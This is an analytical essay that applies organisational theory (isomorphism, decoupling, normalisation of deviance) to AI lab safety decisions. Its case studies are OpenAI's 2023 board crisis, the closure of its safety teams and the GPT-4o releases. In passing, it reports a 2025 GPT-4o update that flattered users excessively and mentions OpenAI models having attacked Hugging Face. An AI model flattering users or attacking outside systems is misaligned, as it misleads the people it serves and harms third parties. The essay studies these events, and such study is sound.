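DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They called this tendency isomorphism and described three sources. Coercive isomorphism comes from laws and from pressure from those an organisation depends on. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that appears successful. A classic example is the Japanese government, which in the late nineteenth century sent officials to study the French police and the British navy before building its own. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members share training and carry their ideas from one employer to the next.

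DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where goals are vague and the technology is poorly understood, and frontier AI fits both descriptions. If they are right, labs' safety policies will come to share headings, thresholds and vocabulary even where the labs' models and customers differ. New safety practices will spread from prestigious labs to newer ones, often through staff who change jobs, before anyone has shown that the practices reduce risk. Conformity under outside pressure (coercive isomorphism) is hard to distinguish from rational calculation, because obeying a regulator is usually in a lab's interest. Copying without evidence of benefit supports the institutional explanation more clearly, though a lab might still calculate that looking normal keeps critics away.

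Organisations can also adopt a formal structure without changing how they work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued this in a 1977 essay on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", which *The New Institutionalism in Organizational Analysis* (1991) places alongside DiMaggio and Powell's among the field's initial formulations. An organisation needs the structures that outsiders regard as proper, but following them strictly might disrupt its work, so its managers keep structure and work apart, a practice called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan's standard example became schools, where administrators check teachers' certificates and pupils' attendance closely but seldom inspect lessons.

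Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In the older kind, people don't carry out the policy. In the newer kind, they carry it out in full, but it does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell thought the newer kind was spreading because outsiders increasingly demand proof that organisations follow their policies.

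Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates the newer kind of decoupling. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, recounts how Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. The prediction for labs is that outside audits will reduce the first kind of decoupling and may increase the second. A lab under audit would complete every evaluation on time, including some that could not detect the danger that worries its own researchers.

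### Duty and competing ideas of what is reasonable

In *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989), James March and Johan Olsen contrasted two ways of deciding. People following a logic of consequences compare the likely results of each option. People following a logic of appropriateness ask what sort of situation they are in, what sort of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. March's favourite example of the second was Don Quixote, who justifies his adventures by what a knight ought to do and hardly considers their likely results.

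In a lab, a security engineer acting on this logic disconnects a system that she believes an intruder has entered, without first estimating the lost revenue. An evaluator refuses to sign an incomplete report whether the launch is a month away or due the next morning. Observing how people behave as caution requires greater sacrifices can help distinguish duty from calculation. People who gradually give way are probably calculating, while a sense of duty better explains those who hold firm and eventually resign. This test is imperfect because a calculating person can also place a very high value on a clear conscience.

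People in one company can also have different ideas of what counts as a good reason. Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio called these ideas institutional logics, meaning the shared, historically formed beliefs and practices through which people make sense of their work. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) applies the theory to decisions about AI and reproduces its main table. In that table, legitimacy comes from personal expertise under the logic of a profession, from the share price under the logic of the market, and from democratic participation under the logic of the state.

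Thornton and Ocasio's own example was American college publishing between 1958 and 1990, when editors who valued books and authors gradually gave way to managers who watched competitors and takeovers. Under the older logic, executive turnover depended mostly on the publisher's internal structure and its executives' positions, but later it depended more on product markets and acquisitions.

Several frontier labs began as research groups and later acquired customers, large investors and government contracts. If institutional logics drive their decisions, a delay that researchers could once justify by scientific doubt should come to need a commercial justification. Sarkar and Faik suggest ways to detect such a shift, including counting phrases such as "return on investment" in company documents. Such a count shows how people justify decisions in writing, but they may have decided for other reasons.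 Public documents are especially poor evidence because lawyers and press officers edit them.

### Warnings that become normal, and rules in use

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, starting in 1981. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged the data.

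In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed their own rules. After each damaged seal, engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and documented this through the official procedure. That judgement became the starting point for the next one. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She had taken seriously the explanation many people accepted, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly gambled with lives, but she rejected it after studying the record. Kroll and colleagues add that some people in NASA's scattered teams and contractors knew of the danger, but nobody put together what they knew.

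It can be reasonable to worry less about a warning after it has proved harmless many times, but it is a mistake to treat a short run of luck as evidence of a safe design. The 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last one were too few to prove much. A shuttle with a 1-in-25 chance of failing on each flight would still have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

Normalisation in a lab would show up as a series of small acceptances. A model behaves oddly in a test, somebody finds an explanation, no harm follows, and the next team classes the same behaviour as expected. The lab becomes more tolerant without anyone deciding that it should. If a lab instead relaxes its standards after weighing risks and benefits, somebody should be able to point to new evidence of safety or show that delay would now hurt the lab more.

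Practice-based accounts examine the work in even more detail. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished two aspects of a routine in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). The ostensive aspect is the routine as people would describe it in general terms, and the performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular day. Everyone at a firm may agree that hiring means attracting candidates, screening them and choosing one, yet no two hirings go the same way. Feldman had earlier watched a university housing office move students into halls year after year. Staff kept adjusting the procedure in response to what had gone wrong the last time, so the routine itself was a source of change.

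On this account, two teams with the same written evaluation will run different tests. One may repeat a test that gives a suspicious result twenty times, while the other repeats it once. Safety can also improve or decline without a change to any document, for instance when reviewers get a new tool that sorts alerts in a different order. The policy is then a poor guide to the decision, so the analyst needs logs, drafts and accounts from people who were present.

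### Evidence from responsible-AI work

The largest body of direct evidence on safety work inside AI companies comes from research on responsible AI, a label that also covers fairness, transparency and privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give this work lower priority than building and launching products. More than 100 found that the available guidelines and tools were too abstract or poorly suited to the job.

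The findings fit several organisational mechanisms. Managers tend to assign new staff and engineers to product development, and product teams set timetables that leave time for only superficial evaluations. Both patterns look like internal politics. Routines have also developed. Early studies describe developers finding bias by chance or discussing it informally, while many studies since 2023 describe established procedures, specialist jobs and, for some people, performance targets for documentation.

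Some evidence also supports decoupling. Deng and colleagues describe companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", citing Lauren Edelman's research on American employers who set up personnel procedures after anti-discrimination law was passed. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith even where practice had not changed. As for rules in use, some practitioners rewrote fairness checklists to suit their own projects. Others ran all the fairness measures in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model.

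Many of these findings are also consistent with a rational-actor explanation. A company may keep its fairness team small because it expects little profit from it. Staff in the studies won more support when customers asked for explainable systems or when regulation seemed likely, and many of them appealed to reputation and long-term profit when they made their case to managers. The evidence for organisational mechanisms is stronger where a company spent money on a procedure and then ran it in a way that could not work. This is hard to explain as profit-seeking unless the company only wanted to appear to have a working procedure.

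Most of these studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier labs build. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and the stakes may produce different dynamics. Safety researchers at a frontier lab may have more standing than a fairness reviewer at a bank, because they often have the same skills as the people who build the models, but they may also face much stronger pressure to launch.

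### Objections to the organisational models

Bendor and Hammond mainly object that Allison's predictions don't follow from his assumptions, partly because he never makes the assumptions clear. They sort models of policymaking into twelve types by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether multiple decision-makers share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison's organisational and political models can both fall into the type with many imperfectly rational people who have conflicting goals and incomplete information, so a fact that supports one model may support the other equally well. For example, a short test period at a lab could be an old routine or the result of an argument that the safety team lost two years ago.

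They also think Allison's version of the rational-actor model was too simple. It leaves out uncertainty, effects over time and opponents who respond, so it was almost bound to do worse than his other models. Race models include much of what he left out, so comparing them with the organisational explanations is a fairer test.

Nor do simple rules always make an organisation predictable. Bendor and Hammond give the rule

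next value = 3.7 × x × (1 − x).

Starting from x = 0.4, it produces 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and it keeps jumping about without settling. A further problem is that real organisations have many rules, some of which conflict, so an analyst can nearly always find one that matches what happened. Bendor and Hammond therefore ask whether anyone could have predicted which rule people would apply. Cyert and March's account of a department store passes that test, but many explanations of a single dramatic decision would not.

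Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of *Essence of Decision* in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), the historian Barton Bernstein accepted that the book had been influential but argued that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor solved some of the conceptual problems of the first. A partial defence is that Allison had presented his original three accounts mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. Despite their criticism, Bendor and Hammond admire how he set explicit alternatives against each other. Neither point establishes the models as tested theories.

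The most serious objection to organisational explanations, which also applies to the rational-actor model, is that they can be made to fit any outcome afterwards. Organisational explanations may even fit more easily, because there are more of them to choose from. If a lab releases a model early, an analyst can say that its safety team lost the argument. If the lab waits, the analyst can say that the team won, and if it launches on the planned date, that it was following its routine. The only good way to answer this objection is to make predictions before seeing the outcome.

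### A common test for every case

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared two theories by studying accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where the parts interact in complicated ways and trouble spreads quickly. Backups can add to the risk by making the system more complex.

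A dangerous system can survive for decades by luck, so the absence of accidental nuclear war did not show that high reliability theory was right. Sagan therefore worked out what else high reliability theory and Perrow's theory each implied, and looked for it in the records. One of his cases was a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968 with nuclear weapons on board. It had been circling there to watch an early-warning radar station, as a backup in case contact with the station was lost. If it had crashed into the station, the sudden loss of both could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that the pattern of near-accidents fitted Perrow's theory better.

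The same approach gives a test in three parts for decisions at AI labs.

The analyst first works out what each explanation would have predicted, using only information from before the decision. For a rational-actor explanation, that information is the lab's goals, as stated or shown in earlier choices, and its position in the race. For an organisational explanation, it is the procedures in force, the reporting lines, and the policies other labs had already published.

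The next step is to look for facts that only one explanation accounts for. Suppose that a lab cuts its safety tests from six weeks to two. Both kinds of explanation could account for the cut, so its timing is more informative than the cut itself. If a calculating lab would make such a cut within days of a rival's launch 80% of the time, and a lab following its own timetable would do so by coincidence 20% of the time, then a cut in those days multiplies the odds in favour of calculation by four. A memo from a month earlier that already set the two-week limit would be evidence for the timetable explanation.

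Some evidence that could support or weaken these explanations is missing. For each mechanism, the table gives a finding that would count against it and a record that could reveal that finding.

| Mechanism | Finding that would count against it | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Staff redesigned the procedure to suit this model's dangers | Earlier test plans |
| Internal politics | People's positions changed with the evidence, whatever their department | Drafts and minutes of meetings |
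| Isomorphism | The lab tested several designs and kept the one that worked best | Notes on how staff wrote the policy |
| Decoupling | A test result stopped or changed a launch | List of decisions altered by tests |
| Appropriateness | People dropped their objections when delay became expensive | Written objections and resignations |
| Institutional logics | The same kind of argument won before and after a change of owners or investors | Board papers over several years |
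| Normalisation of deviance | Staff treated the tenth warning as seriously as the first | Incident logs with severity ratings |
| Practice | Different teams ran the written test in the same way | Raw test logs |

Few of these records are public, so most conclusions have to be provisional. A decision can also have more than one explanation, for instance when competition explains why a lab hurried and routine explains which test it dropped.

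### What outsiders get to see

The public record is a biased sample of safety decisions. Outsiders learn about a lab's internal process mostly when something goes wrong, somebody leaks documents, or a former employee speaks out. A release that went smoothly leaves only a press statement and perhaps a technical report. Suppose a lab makes 100 safety decisions, 90 calmly and 10 amid quarrels or mistakes. If outsiders learn the inside story of 8 troubled decisions and 3 calm ones, 73% of the cases they can study involve trouble, compared with 10% of all the lab's safety decisions.

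This bias favours organisational explanations, because scandals often involve ignored warnings and feuding teams. Former employees' accounts add to it, because someone who resigned over a safety dispute knows a great deal about that dispute and usually less about the concerns that managers dealt with quietly in other departments. Hindsight adds to it too, because a warning is more noticeable when a disaster followed it than when the launch was uneventful.

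Official statements have the opposite bias. A company normally presents a decision as a single, well-reasoned choice, however much people argued over it beforehand. For calm decisions, the official statement may be the only account available, so these decisions tend to look more rational than they were.

Academic research only partly corrects these biases. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and question them about it. Interviews reveal what people remember and are willing to tell, but are less good at revealing habits that nobody notices any more. Vaughan's theory and the practice-based accounts depend most on evidence of such habits.

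Vaughan could reconstruct years of ordinary engineering judgements because the official inquiry into a disaster had collected the papers. Investigations of AI incidents can do something similar for a single lab over a few months. They can show that a mechanism operated in that case, but they cannot show how common it is without records of comparable decisions that ended well.

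## Control of OpenAI: the dismissal of Sam Altman and the safety teams since 2023

Outsiders know an unusual amount about OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 because the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made public text messages, parts of a secret memo and sworn testimony from most of the people involved. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle which of the people involved in the crisis had been honest with the others.

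The witnesses all had something at stake. Musk and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, each run a rival company. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their seats on the board. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record).

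### The board's powers and reasons

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company that built and sold OpenAI's models, and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people in any subject) benefit everyone, rather than to investors. But they depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the company. McCauley testified that they did not trust this information enough to make informed decisions, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

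The board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Sutskever, and three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Altman had told one director, Shivon Zilis, in February 2023 that she had to leave because of her ties to Musk. These departures, rather than a new model or an alarming test result, therefore made the dismissal possible when it happened.

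Altman was also considering who should sit on the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembers it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. McCauley accused Altman of lying to another director about whether McCauley herself wanted Toner removed.

The independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for evidence against Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He testified that he had not checked several claims with the people they concerned,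 because "it didn't occur to me".

On 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed the dismissal, and the next day the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related", according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including creating safe AGI, according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

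So the directors did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular model. The dismissal matters to safety decisions because the board could hardly oversee safety if it could not rely on what the chief executive told it, and because the outcome determined who would make those decisions afterwards.

### Whether releases had the required approval

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified that Altman told her the legal department had said one new model did not need this review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had compared Altman's account with that of Jason Kwon, who then headed the legal department, and found that they differed. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies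 About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker's report that the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

Sutskever's memo included the same accusation, but his testimony does not corroborate it. He had heard the story from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, Sutskever said he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman misreported legal advice, but it does not establish whether the model skipped its review.

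The testimony about a release in India is clearer. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine there before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a great risk, but she objected because the company needed to establish habits it could rely on once its models became more powerful. Because Microsoft deployed the model, the incident also raises the question of how far OpenAI's review bound its largest partner. TechCrunch describes the incident as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

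McCauley made a different complaint about ChatGPT, that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch it publicly. That would be a failure to inform the directors, whether or not the launch needed their approval.

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with the directors' accusations, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". He did not address what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo in any of these answers. The safety board's records and any written advice from Kwon would be better evidence of that than Altman's or Murati's memory.

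A lab that weighs consequences might well skip a safety review of a low-risk model, since the review would delay the release and probably find little. But a lab that expects to build dangerous models later also has a reason to practise reviews on harmless ones. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, argued instead from duty, saying that if a model needs a safety review, the review has to happen. The disagreement over GPT-4 in India is largely about which kind of reasoning people at a lab should use.

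### From dismissal to reinstatement

The directors named Murati interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati was then "strikingly unsupportive" and did not tell her staff that her complaints had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate, while Toner thought only Murati could do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would decide the outcome.

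OpenAI's other executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine an extreme situation in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's co-founders, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. The other directors were much more supportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks soon ended.

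Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, which became trial exhibits. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "very bad". He offered to walk away if that would help, and asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati told him that the board was about to appoint somebody else, who turned out to be Emmett Shear, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, could "help undo this". On Sunday the board said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

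Nadella offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman at Microsoft. By Field's count, more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept unless the whole board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he was on the board himself. He later said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and he said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

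Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors who still opposed him stepped down, and a new board took over.

### Why "OpenAI chose" is a poor description

OpenAI reinstated Altman because power moved from one group to another. Hardly anyone involved changed their mind, so it is misleading to describe the company as a single decision-maker that reconsidered. Toner did not come to prefer Altman, and most employees had never wanted him to go. Sutskever did change sides, but he said that he still stood by his concern for the company's survival, and his misjudgment was about how other people would react.

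For part of the weekend, there was no agreement about whether Altman worked at OpenAI. Murati, the interim chief executive, had apparently rehired him, while the board that had dismissed him still refused to reinstate him. When Altman asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew about the rehiring, she said yes.

Allison's governmental politics model fits these events well. The board had formal authority but little else, while Microsoft had money and computers, and the employees knew how to build the models. The board could quickly replace a chief executive, but not 750 employees. Bendor and Hammond's point about officials who control information also applies, though in an unexpected way. Murati supplied much of the evidence for the dismissal but hid her part in it from her colleagues, so each side could believe for a time that she supported it.

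A good rational-actor reply is that quarrels affected the five days of the crisis, but payoffs determined how it ended. The directors briefly took a valuable company off its profitable course, and the people with the most to lose put it back. According to TechCrunch, the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, which lets employees sell some of their shares. Microsoft had invested heavily and needed the models.

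A simple example shows why Microsoft's offer mattered so much. Suppose an employee values her position at OpenAI at 100 if Altman returns, 40 if he does not but her colleagues stay, and 0 if he does not and they leave. If her best job elsewhere is worth 20, she will leave only if she expects the others to leave, so the board may hope to wait out the threat. If Microsoft guarantees her a job worth 60, leaving is better than staying under the board whatever her colleagues do, and the board has to take the letter seriously. She also gives up little by signing, because she never has to move if the threat works.

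The example assumes that employees cared about their own positions, which we cannot confirm from the letter alone. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, and others because everyone around them had. If money was the main reason, employees with many shares to sell should have signed sooner and at a higher rate than recent recruits with few. Researchers could test this by matching a timed list of signatures to employees' shareholdings. Lawyers stopped Sutskever from saying what his stake was worth, though he denied having worried about losing it.

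People could also support the profitable course for the sake of the mission. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Sutskever made the same link at the trial, saying that without funding "there is no big computer" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*). On this reasoning, profit and the mission both favored reinstating Altman, so his reinstatement is weak evidence of which one people were pursuing.

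The larger weakness of the rational-actor reply is that it explains Altman's reinstatement but not his dismissal. If OpenAI was a business maximising its value, it had no reason to dismiss its chief executive during a share sale. If it was a charity protecting its mission from a chief executive it could not supervise, the dismissal makes sense, but the reinstatement was then a defeat rather than a choice. The account can explain both events only by changing who counts as OpenAI between them.

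### What happened to the safety teams

Sutskever also led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the safety researcher Jan Leike. The team's task was to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company bought more, to less than 7% if the total tripled.

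According to an April 2025 history of OpenAI's safety teams in the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune reported that the Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

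The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more powerful AI, ended that October. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, its leader, Miles Brundage, gave three reasons for going: OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too tight for him, he wanted to be more independent, and he had already told the executives and the board what he thought was missing. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he also praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest of the staff went to other teams.

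Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team too, about sixteen months later, in February 2026. Achiam became chief futurist and has since left the company.

The Preparedness team lasted longer. OpenAI formed it in late 2023 to assess whether models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved in July 2024 to a research post that OpenAI called a "bigger role". A person who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new role seemed much less prominent. Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and became an intern in a team working on healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that preparedness work was already spread over several teams, with all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

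This matters for the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. The Financial Times reported that August that it had, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI's specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, according to a company statement in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article on the technology site TNW. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to work on AI that improves itself. The Financial Times also reported that the work was divided by subject, and neither side disputes that. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether several specialists under one head of safety still count as a team. Part of the change the newspaper described may also have happened more than a year earlier.

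### Four explanations of the pattern

The efficient-reallocation explanation is that OpenAI keeps moving safety work to where it is most useful. Biological and cyber risks require different expertise, and a specialist who sits with the engineers may see a problem sooner than one who reads their reports. TNW adds that warnings to a central team can be filed away instead of acted on, and that nobody appears to have lost a job in the July change. Brundage's account of his team's end also fits this explanation fairly well. But efficiency does not explain the missing computing power, and moving the same projects from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment and then elsewhere must have wasted time and lost knowledge. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

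A company may also use safety teams to signal to outsiders that it is careful. Announcing a team takes little effort, so a careless lab could do it as easily as a careful one. Giving up a fifth of its computers would be far more convincing. If signalling explains the pattern, OpenAI should publicise new teams and close them without publicity, and it did change the leadership of Preparedness twice without a public announcement. Its audience has also changed. In 2023 it was competing for researchers who were worried about safety, whereas by August 2026 it was preparing to sell shares, and Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests". However, Altman had publicly welcomed Scandinaro only six months earlier, which suggests that OpenAI still cared how its safety work looked.

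Decoupling, the gap between formal policy and practice, would explain why the official structure survived so many changes of staff. OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework, an advisory group and a board committee on safety, and it insists that it has a Preparedness team. But in early August 2026, days after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model over cyber capabilities that its framework classes as critical. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which people ignore the policy. However, OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and its models had just attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so embarrassment may have influenced the decision more than the framework did.

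The loss of internal allies best explains the timing of several changes. Superalignment's co-leader had been a director and the chief scientist. After the failed dismissal, he had much less influence, and Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board. The team ended six months later. The Information described Mądry in a headline as "a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman", and a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power. In 2026, Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left the same month that the Preparedness team reportedly broke up.

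But leaders may leave because their teams are losing resources, in which case the departure is a result of the team's decline and not its cause. Leaders also leave other parts of OpenAI. Twelve executives had left in 2026 by the time of TNW's article, including several from finance and sales. A fair test would compare how often safety teams and product teams of the same size lose their leaders and then close.

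On present evidence, Superalignment most likely ended because it lost allies. For AGI Readiness, reallocation is at least as plausible an explanation as the loss of allies. The Preparedness dispute remains open because OpenAI has not published how many people do the work or what authority they have over releases.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The four explanations imply different things about staff, computing power and the ability to stop a release.

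| Explanation | Staff | Computing power | Veto power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient reallocation | About as many people do the same work after a team closes | Safety projects get what they need wherever they sit | Specialists change launches as often as before |
| Signalling | Numbers rise before funding rounds or hearings and fall afterwards | The company promises more than it budgets for | The team has little, because outsiders cannot see it |
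| Decoupling | Posts stay filled, but staff mostly complete required documents | There is enough for required tests and little for unexpected questions | Reviews take place and almost never change a launch |
| Loss of internal allies | People leave or move soon after their sponsor loses influence | Requests succeed until the sponsor loses influence | Objections succeed only while the sponsor can take them higher |

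The most useful single record would be Superalignment's requests for computing power, with the date and answer of each. If managers refused them from July 2023 onwards, while Sutskever was still a director, the loss of allies cannot have caused the shortage. If managers granted them until November and refused them afterwards, the loss of allies probably did cause it. Judging the 20% promise would also require knowing how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how it planned to spread the team's share over the four years.

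Staff numbers need similar care. A count by team name would show a collapse in July 2026 even if everyone still did the same job, and a count by job title could miss staff moving from testing models to writing reports. Timesheets or project lists from before and after each change would be more reliable.

Veto power is the hardest to measure. A safety team that never blocks a launch may have no influence, or product managers may fix problems early because they know the team could block one. The record should therefore include objections and the changes that followed, as well as blocked launches. For August 2026, it would help to know who first proposed slowing the model, whether that person had worked on the Preparedness team, and whether anyone more senior could have refused.

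## Two GPT-4o releases: the short safety test of 2024 and the flattering update of 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the same month that Sutskever and Leike left the company. Safety staff had asked for more time to test the model but did not get it. GPT-4o could handle speech and images as well as text, and it became the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI had run its usual tests and the results looked good, but it released the update even though some experienced testers thought something was wrong.

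### A launch date that would not move

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. Three people told the newspaper that the safety team felt pressure to rush a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set a launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises the story. Employees received invitations to a launch party before the testing began. The Safety Advisory Group learned it would have limited time to analyse the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024).

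An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that staff had completed all the tests on a compressed timetable, which was "just not the best way to do it", and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, gathered a similar account from anonymous current and former employees. Teams had nine days for the safety assessment and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes postponed launches when safety staff asked, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. One source said that the testing was not entirely finished or verified at launch, although preliminary results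 indicated that the model was safe. That conflicts with the preparedness team member's account, unless staff had run every test but had not yet checked all the results.

The party, though it attracted a lot of attention, is weak evidence because companies plan parties in advance and can cancel them. Murati's answer is more informative because it suggests that OpenAI had an informal way of postponing launches, which had worked before but failed here.

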